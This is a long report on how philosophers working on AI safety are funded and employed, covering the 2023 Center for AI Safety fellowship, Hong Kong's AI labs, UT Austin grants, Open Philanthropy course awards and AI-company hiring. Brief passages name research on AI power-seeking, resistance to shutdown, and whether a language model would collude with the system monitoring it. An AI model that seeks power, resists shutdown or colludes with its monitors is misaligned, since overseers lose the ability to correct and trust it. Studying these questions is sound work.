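Even the clear changes of subject are hard to attribute to the fellowship. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than six weeks before the fellows started work, and many philosophers with no connection to the Center began writing about AI in the following year. Also, people who apply to spend seven months on AI safety already want to work on it, and a committee that looks for exceptional researchers will choose people who would have published a lot anyway.

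The philosophy graduates whom Jennings tracked are a poor comparison group for the fellows, who were selected by competition and four of whom already had faculty posts when they applied. A fairer comparison would be with the applicants whom the Center interviewed and turned down, because they had wanted to do the same work and lived through the same boom in AI.

Even that comparison would provide little evidence, because the group is so small. Suppose that nine of the twelve fellows still worked on AI safety in 2026, against six of twelve rejected finalists. The fellowship would appear to have raised the share from 50 to 75 percent. But if it had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about 40 percent of the time.

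The joint papers are better evidence that the fellowship had an effect. The four fellows who wrote about research participants came from Stanford, Munich, Maryland and New York University, and D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin wrote an article together on language models and biological risks. Those papers would probably not exist if the Center had not brought their authors to San Francisco, though this doesn't show that the authors would otherwise have written less about AI.

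The professors may have been the best value for the funder. In effect, the Center used a donor's money to provide the retraining leave that Chappell had in mind. Suppose a professor spends two-fifths of the working week on research and, after the fellowship, gives half of that time to AI safety for 25 years. The university would then pay for the equivalent of five full-time years of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy would have spent at most about $119,000 to start it, far less than an endowed chair costs.

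The calculation only works if the professor would not have turned to AI safety otherwise, and if the new interest lasts. Laskowski's interest shows some signs of lasting. MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski* describes two projects on language models from his time at the Center and more recent work on whether a machine could have a moral conscience. His job does not depend on continuing this work, however, so he could move to another subject.

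Junior fellows could work in the field for longer than senior fellows, but only if someone hires them. The fellowship gave them publications and contacts, but no job afterwards. If a junior fellow can't find an academic post, the funder must either pay for them again or accept that someone it invested in will leave philosophy.

### Why there was no second round

The organizers had hoped to repeat the fellowship the following year if the first round went well. By autumn 2023, D'Alessandro understood that it would not be repeated "at least in the foreseeable future", but he did not know whether money was the reason.

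Open Philanthropy also gave the Center $4,025,729 in general support, nearly three times the fellowship grant, and the Center could in principle have spent some of that on more philosophers. But a second round of the fellowship would have competed with the Center's other commitments, including a textbook, its advice to governments and a computing cluster that about 200 safety researchers used for free. In its 2023 review, the Center credited the cluster with 32 papers and the fellowship with 21, though these totals don't measure quality.

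Disappointment with the results seems an unlikely explanation, unless the Center kept it private. In 2026 it presented the philosophy fellowship as a success when advertising a new program of similar size, mainly for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations. The Center now expects some of the most important insights about AI's effects on society to come from people trained to think about markets, legal systems and international politics. Clarifying the concepts that seemed vague in 2022 may have become a lower priority than studying laws and institutions.

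The new fellowship was also much shorter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) offered $25,000 for twelve weeks, from 1 June to 21 August, or about $2,100 a week. Fellows had to pay for their own housing. A summer program is easier for professors because they don't need to take leave from teaching. The Center wanted projects that could produce early results within three to six months. The fellows included Christian Turner, an associate professor of law, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's *Turner, Christian*.

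Political philosophers could apply because the Center named their field as adjacent to its three main fields. A philosophical logician with no record in AI, as Goldstein once was, would have found it much harder to justify applying.

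## Hong Kong: fixed-term researchers around permanent professors

Three of the twelve philosophers in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship have worked at the University of Hong Kong: Nathaniel Sharadin, Simon Goldstein and Frank Hong. According to the university's *Philosophy Labs@HKU*, the philosophy department runs two research groups, the AI & Humanity Lab and the Hong Kong Ethics Lab, which hold seminars, workshops and public events.

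In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong's *Full-time Teaching Staff* listed eleven assistant, associate and full professors of philosophy. Six of them lead the AI & Humanity Lab, according to its *People* page. Goldstein lists AI safety first among his research interests and also writes on AI welfare, and Sharadin works on alignment and the regulation of AI. The director, Herman Cappelen, has written about AI risk, but much of his work is on whether AI systems understand language and think.

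### How the professors arrived

The department's website shows when it created each professor's page, which is a rough guide to when that person arrived.

| Professor | Page created | Rank in April 2026 | Did the university create the post for AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Cappelen | July 2020 | Chair professor | No sign of it |
| Rachel Sterken | July 2020 | Associate professor | No sign of it |
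| Nathaniel Sharadin | August 2021 | Assistant professor | No sign of it |
| Brian Wong | July 2023 | Assistant professor | Probably not |
| Boris Babic | September 2023 | Associate professor | Almost certainly |
| Simon Goldstein | March 2024 | Associate professor | Probably |

The University of Hong Kong hired both Babic and Wong through a campaign to recruit 100 professors in all fields. It wanted at least the first ten to be specialists in data science and AI for a new institute. Babic, who studies the law and ethics of AI, especially in medicine, holds a joint appointment in that institute, the philosophy department and the law faculty. Wong works mainly on authoritarian governments and historical injustice, so his post was probably not one of those. *HKU Global Professoriate Recruitment Campaign* describes the 100 posts as "above and beyond" the university's normal hiring, so Babic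 probably did not take a place that would otherwise have gone to an ethicist or a logician.

Goldstein's post is harder to classify. In spring 2023 the AI & Humanity Lab announced a professorship in the philosophy of AI or technology in its *News*. The University of Hong Kong advertised what was apparently the same job on PhilJobs, for August 2023, but left the area of specialization open. Goldstein was still at Australian Catholic University that November, when he spoke at the lab's workshop on AI agency and wellbeing, and he had moved to Hong Kong by March 2024.

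If this was the job he got, the fellowship probably helped him, because applications closed on 31 May 2023, halfway through his months in San Francisco, and he could apply as someone already working on AI. He would then be the clearest case of a fellow whose new subject led to a lasting post, although he already had a faculty job.

Cappelen, Sterken and Sharadin hold general philosophy posts, and nothing suggests that these posts require them to keep working on AI. Cappelen had already turned to AI by 2021, when he and Josh Dever published *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on what gives AI systems' output its meaning. Sharadin's 2022 book was on epistemology, and the department still lists only ethics and epistemology as his fields.

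Some of the six may not have tenure. The university now considers assistant professors for tenure before the end of a second three-year contract. If Sharadin has the same terms and started in August 2021, his tenure decision is due by the summer of 2027. Under the same terms, Wong's would be due by 2029.

### The search for another professor

The University of Hong Kong department advertised another professorship for August 2025, open to any specialization, but its April 2026 staff list included nobody who had arrived since Goldstein. Either the search failed or the new hire had not yet started.

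For the next post, starting in August or September 2026, the University of Hong Kong accepted any specialization but required "an interest in – and commitment to" teaching and research in the philosophy or ethics of AI. The professor would teach three or four courses a year. The department moved the application deadline from 30 April to 30 June. A tenure-track listing that appears to be for this job, or a very similar one, was on PhilJobs again in November. At the start of December, the lab's list of members included no new professor.

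This is the group's best evidence of a permanent commitment to AI, because the university made AI a condition of a tenure-track post. The post may be new, or it may be the 2025 post advertised again with AI added. Neither advertisement mentions safety, and a specialist in the ethics of medical software would qualify as easily as someone who studies alignment.

In late 2025 the University of Hong Kong listed this professorship on PhilJobs with an open specialization, so a keyword count like Lassiter's could have missed it at first. By April 2026 the listing under the same reference number gave the specialization as "Ethics of AI, Philosophy".

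### Seven advertisements for postdocs

Between September 2024 and April 2026 the university advertised at least seven times for postdocs connected with the two labs or with IDEAS, a center for AI ethics and governance that Cappelen and Babic run in the data science institute.

| Advertised | Subject | Length | Terms for staying longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ethics and value theory | 2 years | Possible third year |
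| December 2024 | Computer science with philosophy or law | 1 or 2 years | Renewal depends on performance and "funding availability" |
| January 2025 | AI welfare | 2 years | None stated |
| May 2025 | Philosophy of AI | 2 years | Possible third year |
| June 2025 | Philosophy of AI, second advertisement | 2 years | Possible third year |
| December 2025 | Ethics and value theory | 2 years | Possible third year |
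| April 2026 | Philosophy of AI and journal editing | 2 years, "subject to performance and funding" | None stated |

The two posts in value theory belong to the Hong Kong Ethics Lab and need not involve AI. In 2024 the University of Hong Kong added a note saying that its application page had asked for a proposal on AI because of a "clerical error". Someone may have copied the page from an earlier AI job. For its *Post-doctoral Fellow in Philosophy* post for August 2026, the university again asked for a proposal in ethics, broadly understood, and promised a generous research budget.

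The general posts in the philosophy of AI give researchers a good deal of freedom. Applicants to the University of Hong Kong in May 2025 wrote a proposal of up to five pages on a topic of their choice, so a successful applicant could have spent two or three years studying how to keep an AI agent from seeking power. The university advertised again in June and told earlier applicants that they need not reapply, which suggests that both advertisements were for the same vacancy. Repeat advertisements can inflate a city's position in a ranking like Lassiter's, where Hong Kong is near the top.

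The University of Hong Kong's *Post-doctoral Fellow in AI welfare* was the only one of the seven posts with a stated subject close to safety. Goldstein was to supervise the fellow, who would take part in both labs and help organize events at the Ethics Lab. The university preferred applicants with a background in the philosophy of AI, ethics or the philosophy of mind, but also invited people from other fields who were "willing to learn about AI welfare". The job could therefore have retrained someone from another field, as the San Francisco fellowship did, but over a period more than three times as long. The deadline was 31 January 2025, though the department later accepted applications on PhilJobs until 31 March.

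Anyone who took the post in August 2025 would have to leave in August 2027 unless the university made a new offer, and would probably start applying for other jobs in autumn 2026.

The journal post has the least secure terms. The University of Hong Kong made even the postdoc's first two years depend on funding, while in the data science institute only a renewal depended on it. Half of the job is the fellow's own research on AI. The other half is running *Philosophy of AI*, a journal with editors in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Germany, which includes organizing peer review and writing to authors and referees.

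*Philosophy of AI* charges neither authors nor readers, so it has no obvious income to pay a manager. In effect, the university or an outside funder subsidizes the journal with half a salary. Editing also leaves the fellow less time to publish. The University of Hong Kong extended the review of applications from May to 31 July 2026, perhaps because few people wanted the job on these terms.

### Who took the posts

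In July 2026 the department's *Post-doctoral Fellow* page at the University of Hong Kong listed only one person, Lee Elkin, who works on AI, decision theory and ethics. His own page dates from October 2023, before any of the seven advertisements. The list included no one in the AI welfare post, which was due to start a year earlier. The university may have failed to fill that post, or the website may be out of date, but the seven advertisements alone don't show that seven philosophers were hired.

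Elkin previously worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London and at universities in the Netherlands, Poland and France. If he came to Hong Kong in October 2023 on the usual terms, even his third year would have ended in October 2026. The lab still listed him at the start of December, so he may have a longer contract.

An older version of the AI & Humanity Lab's *People* page lists Hong as the lab's postdoc, but the current version does not. He has probably left, and his next job is unknown. He would be the group's only former postdoc, so candidates have no placement record for judging their job prospects after the postdoc.

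It is easier to see who has joined the group. Sean Donahue, who studies the legitimacy of online platforms and of government by AI, finished a postdoc at the Australian National University and became an assistant lecturer in Hong Kong, which is also a fixed-term job.

### Teaching posts and a master's degree

The group has more assistant lecturers than postdocs. Of the nine assistant lecturers on the April 2026 staff list, four work on AI and are affiliates of the AI lab: Donahue, Alice Wong, Kangyu Wang and Zacharus Gudmunsen. Alice Wong, whose doctorate is in computational data science, lists AI safety as one of her fields.

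The University of Hong Kong's *Assistant Lecturer in the School of Humanities (Philosophy)* (2026) lists the terms for such jobs: two years, possibly renewable, with a gratuity and retirement contributions worth up to 10 percent of salary. The holder teaches undergraduates and students on two master's programs, one of them in AI, Ethics and Society. Cappelen directs this one-year degree, which the lab first advertised in 2023. Kangyu Wang works on an undergraduate program in AI and data science.

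These lecturers depend on students more than on foundations. A master's program brings in fees, and a department that has promised courses on AI needs people to teach them. If applications fell, the university could let the two-year contracts run out. Teaching also takes up much of the week, so lecturers have to fit any safety work around marking and advising.

Doctoral students may have the longest guaranteed term of the temporary members. On a news page titled *Frank Hong*, the AI & Humanity Lab announces a limited number of four-year fellowships each year for PhD students in the philosophy of AI.

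### Who pays

Hong Kong's public research funds support the group, but the one grant with a published amount is too small to pay for a postdoc. The government-backed General Research Fund awarded Cappelen HK$488,000 (about US$63,000) over three years from January 2024, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Can AIs and humans understand each other?* That is about US$21,000 a year. The whole sum would barely cover one year of the Illinois postdoc's minimum salary, but it can pay for a part-time assistant, travel and workshops.

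Private money is also involved, on unknown terms. The Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science is presumably named after a donor. The University of Hong Kong's *Post-doctoral Fellow* of December 2024 was a job in that institute, so the foundation may have paid for it. The foundation may also contribute to Babic's salary, though the university could equally pay its professors there from general income. The university's *Research Project Overview and Description* lists the funding source for a separate project of Babic's as a "Staff Seed Fund (pending)", which sounds like a small internal grant still awaiting approval.

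It is unknown who paid for the AI welfare post, the general philosophy of AI posts and the journal post. The welfare post looks the most likely to have had an outside funder, because its single narrow subject, preselected supervisor and lack of a third-year option would all fit a project grant. But a department can also create such a post from its own reserves. The Center for AI Safety was once an external affiliate of the lab but no longer appears as one. The affiliation is evidence of cooperation, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke at a March 2024 workshop on testing AI systems, but nothing connects the Center's money to any Hong Kong salary.

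Visitors probably cost the university little. Kate Vredenburgh (listed by the lab as Kaitlyn) visited from the London School of Economics for ten weeks in early 2025, while she held a four-year fellowship from UK Research and Innovation.

### What depends on renewable money

The university most likely funds the professors' posts from its own budget, which in Hong Kong includes a large public subsidy. None of these posts has a known end date tied to a grant. If every temporary contract lapsed, the lab would still have its director and five principal investigators, as long as Sharadin and Wong passed their reviews.

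Without the fixed-term posts, the group would have much less time for research. If a professor spends two-fifths of the week on research, as assumed in the estimate for the Center's fellows, six professors provide the equivalent of 2.4 full-time researchers across all subjects. The AI welfare post, one general philosophy of AI post and the research half of the journal post would add 2.5 if the university filled them all. These three temporary jobs could therefore double the group's research time, but the group could lose that increase if funding were interrupted.

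The group's work on safety and welfare is more fragile than its size suggests, because it depends mainly on Goldstein and Sharadin. If Goldstein left, the department would have a good reason to hire another philosopher of AI because of the master's degree, but no particular reason to choose one who works on catastrophic risk.

### Other universities in Hong Kong

Lingnan University, a smaller public institution, has named risk as a subject more explicitly. Its philosophy department set up the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre in January 2022. Lingnan's advertisement *Research Assistant Professor, Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre* offered a contract of up to three years from August 2026 to a specialist in the philosophy of AI or the ethics of risk. Despite the title, the post is fixed-term and for someone within five years of a doctorate. The holder teaches three courses a year, plays a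 "central part" in running a master's degree in AI and the Future, and applies for grants from the Research Grants Council, Hong Kong's public research funder.

The Council has paid for much larger philosophy projects than Cappelen's. It awarded HK$7,798,380 (about US$1 million) to Lingnan University's *Philosophy of Contemporary and Future Science*, a general project on science running from January 2022 to June 2027. The grant very probably pays for two fixed-term postdocs that Lingnan advertised under the same name, with AI as one of several possible fields. Research closer to safety has received far less. Lingnan's *Survival, Value and Existential Risk* had HK$156,000 (about US$20,000) for two years.

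At the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Linus Huang studies how to align AI with human values across cultures, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. It is unclear from his title, Vice-Chancellor Assistant Professor, whether the post can become permanent. Hong Kong Baptist University's Ethical and Theoretical AI Lab announced plans to recruit researchers over three years and to work with companies including Huawei, but did not specify how many of the researchers would be philosophers.

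One philosopher, Adrian Yee, has moved from a temporary post in the city to a tenure-track one. Like the fellows from Oxford, he found the lasting job at a different university. He started at Lingnan in August 2023 in a job he describes as "Non-Tenure-Track" (Yee 2024), and three months later he became co-director of the AI master's degree. He is now a tenure-track assistant professor at Hong Kong Baptist University, where he works on AI in warfare and national security.

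## Texas: grants to philosophers who already have posts

In December 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and "field-building", which means drawing more people into a subject. Good Ventures names Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, and Brad Knox, a computer scientist, as leaders of the work. It is mostly unclear what the money paid for.

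### The AI+Human Objectives Initiative

The money supports the AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), a group that studies the alignment, safety and social impact of AI, especially how AI agents make decisions. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists 13 faculty members. Four are philosophers, three are computer scientists and two are linguists. The others work in journalism, economics, information studies and the business school.

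The philosophers are Tarsney, Harvey Lederman, Josh Dever and Mark Budolfson, who also belongs to the geography department. Dever has written on AI with Herman Cappelen of the Hong Kong lab. Tarsney was previously assistant director for philosophy at GPI in Oxford and works mainly on ethics and decision theory.

While he was still in Texas, Tarsney described AI in his PhilPeople profile, *Christian Tarsney*, as something he had "recently started thinking about". His later Foresight Institute profile, *Christian Tarsney*, includes the question of how to define deceptiveness, power-seeking and corrigibility (letting people correct it or switch it off) in an artificial agent. That question belongs to AI safety in the narrow sense, so his interests moved toward the subject at about the time of the grant. But several of his former GPI colleagues moved the same way, and the award may have followed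 his interest rather than caused it.

Knox's research shows why a computer scientist might want philosophers nearby. *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research* (Wolman, 2025) describes his objection to how news feeds infer what people want. Many feeds assume that users click on whatever they value most, but people also click because something tempts them or because they can't tell in advance what they will find. A system that maximizes clicks therefore learns to offer material that its users later regret. Knox's team has also studied how people form the preferences that developers use to train language models. Ethicists and decision theorists have long asked when a choice reveals what someone really values, and Tarsney and Lederman are well placed to help with that question.

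The group existed in some form before the grant, so Open Philanthropy was paying to expand work that had already begun. UT Austin's *Language, Mind, and Ethics in AI* lists seven of the 13 as speakers at a workshop on 30 October 2024, where Lederman shared a slot with Kyle Mahowald, a linguist. Wolman's *Three Researchers to Focus on Cross-Cutting Themes in Ethical AI* (2024) reports that Knox had led a theme on AI alignment and safety since 2023 within Good Systems, the university's research program on ethical AI.

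### The leaders' own posts

Most of the 13 appear to have ordinary faculty jobs, but the two who led the grant did not. Tarsney was a senior research fellow in the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative. Knox is a research associate professor, according to UT Austin's *Brad Knox*. American universities usually give that title to researchers who are not on the tenure track and rely heavily on grants for their pay.

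Tarsney left in July 2025, seven months after the award, to become an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The grant stayed in Texas because the university had received it. By November the co-leaders were Knox, Lederman and Mahowald. Lederman, a full professor, has since moved to Anthropic. Of the original four philosophers, only Dever and Budolfson remain, and neither is listed as a co-leader.

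A professor with a permanent post may still leave. This is a particular risk for a funder that backs established philosophers, because they are the ones other employers most want to hire.

### One award or two

On 17 November 2025, UT Austin announced that AHOI had received a grant from Coefficient Giving. The summary on the university's *Cross-Cutting Themes* does not include the amount. This appears to be a second award, because it was announced eleven months after the first, has different leaders, and is described as money that "will fund" the group's work.

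The announced grant was probably the same award under the funder's new name. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that month, and Tarsney's departure explains the change of leaders. A week after the announcement, Wolman mentioned a single Coefficient Giving grant, listed it with Knox's achievements of the previous year, and described AHOI as a two-year initiative within it. He would have had good reason to mention both awards if a new one had just arrived. But eleven months is a long time for a university to wait before announcing a grant, so this may have been a renewal.

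The money runs out in December 2026 if the two years began when Open Philanthropy made the award, or in late 2027 if the university counted them from the announcement.

### What the money could buy

The group holds talks and runs a mailing list for people at the university. On its website, it credits Open Philanthropy with supporting its "research and other activities" but doesn't name any postdoc, student or visitor paid from the grant. How the grant is spent therefore has to be inferred from what such grants usually cover.

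Many American professorships, like the one at South Carolina, pay for nine months of the year, so a grant can pay the professor to do research in the summer. It can also pay someone else to teach one of the professor's courses, or fund postdocs and doctoral students. When the grant ends, the professor returns to the normal salary and teaching load, the postdocs leave, and the department has no more professors than before.

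These options differ considerably in price. Suppose relief from one course costs $15,000 and frees a tenth of the professor's working year, a month of summer salary costs $16,000, and a postdoc costs $90,000 a year. The table shows how much full-time research the university could buy with $442,500, half of the award, if it spent that whole sum on one option.

| Use of $442,500 | Quantity | Equivalent full-time research years |
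|---|---|---|
| Postdocs | 4.9 postdocs for a year | 4.9 |
| Teaching relief | 29.5 courses | 3.0 |
| Summer salary | 27.7 months | 2.3 |

Postdocs provide the most research for the money, but they need other jobs within a year or two. Professors who take teaching relief, like those in the San Francisco fellowship, may keep working on safety afterwards at their university's expense.

The Texas professors, though, were more likely than those fellows to have worked on AI even without the money. More than half of AHOI's members had given talks on AI before the award. The grant may have shifted some of them from questions about language and mind toward safety, but the membership list isn't enough to tell.

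### Why the grant did not become a professorship

The $885,000 award was far too small to endow a post. At the 4 percent used in the Oxford example, it would yield $35,400 a year, a little over half the minimum salary of the Illinois postdoc.

The grant money could have started a new faculty post, however, if the university had promised to take over the salary later. At $150,000 a year for a new assistant professor, it would have lasted nearly six years, roughly until the tenure review.

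UT Austin was already paying for such posts itself. In January 2024 it announced a multimillion-dollar program to recruit AI faculty, with the provost's office funding tenured, tenure-track and "professional-track" positions. UT Austin's *'Year of AI' Faculty Recruitment Initiative Aims to Bring More World-Class Professors* (2024) names the College of Liberal Arts, which includes philosophy, as one of four schools that would get most of the positions. Philosophy still had to compete with the college's other departments, and the department might have hired someone who studies machine consciousness rather than AI safety. A search would also have taken about a year, whereas the existing professors could start at once.

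When the grant ends, the remaining professors will keep their jobs and can keep writing together. The alignment theme in Good Systems could also continue, as long as Knox has a salary. But another of the program's themes has already ended. Two postdocs joined Good Systems in 2024 to lead themes on AI at work and on AI, knowledge and power, and UT Austin now lists the theme on work as a past one. The university doesn't explain why it ended, but a theme that depends on one postdoc can easily end when the contract does.

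### Open Philanthropy's smaller awards to philosophers

The Texas award was large for a project led by a philosopher, but the same funder gave more to one of AHOI's computer scientists. Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity (how much work a computer must do to solve a problem), received $1,650,000 over three years for research applying his field to AI safety, according to Good Ventures.

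Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists 24 grants with amounts, of which the philosophers' $885,000 award is the eighth largest. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative received $5,423,018, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on trends in AI received $3,600,000. None of the grant titles, including the Texas one, mentions philosophy.

Most of the other awards to philosophers paid for teaching. Open Philanthropy invited academics to apply for funding to develop new courses on AI risk, pandemics and other catastrophic risks, or on broader questions relevant to its grantmaking. It said it would also pay to turn an existing course into a free online one. The smallest award in the table below is Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*. Information about the Princeton award comes from *Princeton University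 — Existential Risk Course Development*, a page in Longterm Wiki's independent database of grants.

A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed date.

| University and lead | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, Jared Moore | July 2022 | $15,524 | Course on the philosophy of AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Munich, William D'Alessandro | – | $19,000 | Course on longtermism | Open Philanthropy |
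| Princeton, Adam Elga and Calvin Baker | September 2022 | $27,555 | Seminar on longtermism and existential risk | Longterm Wiki |
| Southern California, Jake Nebel | October 2021 | $33,000 | Course on longtermism | Good Ventures |
| Seton Hall, Travis Timmerman | – | $39,780 | Course on longtermism | Open Philanthropy |
| Michigan, Anna Edmonds | – | $50,300 | Course on ethical reasoning and a textbook | Good Ventures |
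| Illinois, Ben Levinstein | – | $58,141 | Course on computing and humanity's future, including alignment | Open Philanthropy |
| Illinois, Ben Levinstein | – | $80,000 | Research on AI alignment | Open Philanthropy |
| UT Austin, Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox | December 2024 | $885,000 | AI safety research and field-building | Good Ventures |

The nine awards total $1,208,300, and Texas accounts for almost three-quarters of that. Open Philanthropy's single grant for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship and competition prizes was larger than all nine awards combined. The Oxford institutes received about 31 times as much. Open Philanthropy's heavy spending on philosophers mostly went to institutes that employed them or to an outside nonprofit that hosted them for a few months.

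The table is probably incomplete. Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 other grants by the same funder, which has no category for philosophy, so an award to a philosopher is easy to miss if its description gives only a name and a topic. One large missing research award would change the comparison with Oxford, though a few missing course grants would hardly affect it.

Only two of the seven courses name AI as a subject, and their grants total $73,665. Four others concern longtermism or existential risk. Those four probably include some weeks on AI, but they could focus mostly on future generations or the ethics of population size.

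### What a course can leave behind

A course award costs far less than a post, but its effects could last longer than a postdoc's contract. If Washington taught Moore's course to 30 students a year for ten years, Open Philanthropy would have paid about $52 per student. Some of those students might go on to a doctorate in the subject. A department can also cite a popular course when it argues for its next hire.

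The benefits of a course grant depend on someone continuing to teach the course. D'Alessandro left Munich for the San Francisco fellowship and then went to Oxford, so someone else would have had to take over his longtermism course. A grant to a permanent professor such as Levinstein is safer in this respect. Levinstein received $138,141 in total for a course and research, and Illinois did not have to create a post for either.

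The Michigan award helped Edmonds with an introductory course and a textbook on ethical reasoning. A textbook depends less on one person, since other universities can use it without hiring anyone new.

### The Buterin fellowship

A funder can also choose a researcher and have a university host them. The Future of Life Institute does this with a postdoctoral fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Fellows receive $80,000 a year for up to three years and a $10,000 fund for research expenses, according to University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. The stipend is $18,000 a year more than the Illinois postdoc's minimum salary.

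The subject is much narrower than in most philosophy advertisements. Fellows must work on "AI existential safety", which the funder defines as research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and on which kinds of research could reduce the risk. The definition also includes technical research that could make the risk extremely low.

A philosopher could qualify under the first part. Dmitri Gallow, for example, has studied whether agents with different goals would all seek power, which is one of the main ways safety researchers expect a catastrophe to happen. Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown might qualify under the second. It is unclear whether any philosopher has held the fellowship. The Future of Life Institute has a profile of Thornley at MIT, but the profile doesn't show that the institute pays him.

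Applicants also need a mentor. A computer scientist may find one easily, since many machine learning departments have someone who works on safety. A new philosophy PhD has fewer people to ask, and a mentor in computer science might not be able to judge a paper on decision theory or write a useful reference for a philosophy job.

Grants to existing professors can help supply mentors. If a two-year grant lets a decision theorist in Texas become a specialist on AI agents, that professor can later mentor a fellow whom someone else pays.

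The choice of funding also determines who risks losing a job when the money ends. In the Buterin scheme, the fellow has to find another job after three years, while the mentor stays. When a professor receives a research grant, the people hired with it bear the risk. The professor loses only the time the grant freed up, unless the professor also depends on grants, as Knox probably does.

### Other foundations

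Other foundations support philosophers who study AI, but they seldom name safety or welfare as the purpose. In 2026 David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia, became one of six senior fellows in AI2050, a program of the foundation Schmidt Sciences. *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*, from the UVA School of Data Science, describes his subject as human-AI values, including how AI could reshape what people value. This is close to alignment, but the university does not present it as safety research. According to Schmidt Sciences, AI2050 senior fellowships last two years and are open only to people nominated by others.

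AI welfare has had a less reliable funder than AI safety. *An update from Good Ventures* reports that Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, decided to stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. It later became open to funding work on the moral status of digital minds. None of the nine awards in the table mentions AI welfare.

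Professors can still apply to Coefficient Giving for safety work. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes two programs that take applications at any time, one for building the field and one for people moving into AI safety careers. Ohio State faculty have won over $800,000 from the funder, nearly as much as the Texas award, for research on questions such as whether a language model would collude with the system that monitors it. That research is technical, but the career program could suit a philosopher who wants to retrain.

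## AI companies as employers and funders of philosophers

Press coverage in 2026 dealt mostly with philosophers who work for AI companies, not with company money for university posts, and sometimes presented the hiring as a recovery for the whole subject. *Philosophy Now*, a popular magazine, reported a "jobs bonanza" that summer, noting that the 2024 unemployment rate was 5.1 percent for American philosophy graduates and 7 percent for computer science graduates. Those rates are weak evidence about hiring by AI companies, because they count graduates employed in any job and date from before most of the reported hiring.

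### How many philosophers the companies employ

Reporters have struggled to find out how many philosophers AI companies have hired. Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the trend for The Economist, said in NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he could not get good numbers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said his company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026), but he gave no figure.

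The New York Times came closest to a count of philosophers at AI companies. In July 2026 it found at least six each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Meyer in *First the revenge of the trades, now the humanities are laughing*.

In March 2026, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* listed four philosophers at Anthropic (Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion) and five at Google DeepMind (Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas, "and probably others"). Readers added more in the comments, and the site added Harvey Lederman in July, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* also places Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind.

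Together these sources list 16 people: six at Anthropic, eight at Google (including DeepMind), one at Meta and one at Microsoft. The total agrees well with the newspaper's minimum, but the two counts are not fully independent, since reporters and philosophers probably know of the same prominent people. Both counts could easily miss someone who took an ordinary research job at a company and stopped publishing philosophy.

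The number also depends on who counts as a philosopher. Heather Whitney, one of the six at Anthropic, has finished all of a philosophy doctorate except the dissertation, but she works there as a lawyer. Lisa Miracchi Titus works on policy at Meta. So a count of people whose job is to do philosophy would be smaller than 16. Google DeepMind did advertise a job titled "Philosopher" in April.

A count that included consultants would be much larger. Samuel Elgin wrote in a comment on Daily Nous that he does light consultancy for AI firms. He gives a model a moral dilemma, questions the weak points in its answer, and writes the firm a report on how well it reasoned. Another commenter does the same kind of work.

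The highest figure in circulation probably also includes consultants. The Week reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to have employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" while designing ChatGPT's rules, but Altman had spoken of consulting them. Neither Daily Nous nor its readers named any philosopher who still works at OpenAI, so it is very hard to believe that the company employed hundreds.

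### What they left

For seven of the 16, there is enough information to tell what position they held before joining the company, or still hold.

| Philosopher | Company | Academic position | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Miracchi Titus | Meta | Associate professor, University of Pennsylvania | Permanent |
| Ben Levinstein | Anthropic | Professor, University of Illinois | Permanent |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic | Professor, UT Austin; still teaching at New York University (NYU) | Permanent |
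| Adam Bales | Google DeepMind | Research fellow, GPI, Oxford | Temporary |
| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic | None; worked at Open Philanthropy | No academic post |
| Heather Whitney | Anthropic | Doctoral student, NYU | No academic post |
| Ken Archer | Microsoft | Doctoral student | No academic post |

Companies have recruited at least three philosophers who held permanent academic posts. Lederman has kept a university role, and Daily Nous does not report whether Levinstein resigned from Illinois or took leave, so Titus may be the only one who has left academia entirely.

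Open Philanthropy had paid for Levinstein's course and his alignment research at Illinois. If he has left the university, the course will continue only if someone else teaches it. His move is less of a loss for Open Philanthropy, because the company he joined works on alignment.

Some philosophers work in industry and then return to academia, or do both at once. David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while he held jobs first at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Pak-Hang Wong worked in industry and now has an academic job again. Tim O'Keefe spent the year after his doctorate at Cycorp, an older AI firm that hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" to express common-sense knowledge in formal logic. He now works on ancient philosophy.

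### The dispute over scale

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, described departures from philosophy departments as a "haemorrhaging". Brian Leiter called this "obviously nonsense" in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (Leiter Reports). He argued that there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs and only a handful of people are leaving for AI companies.

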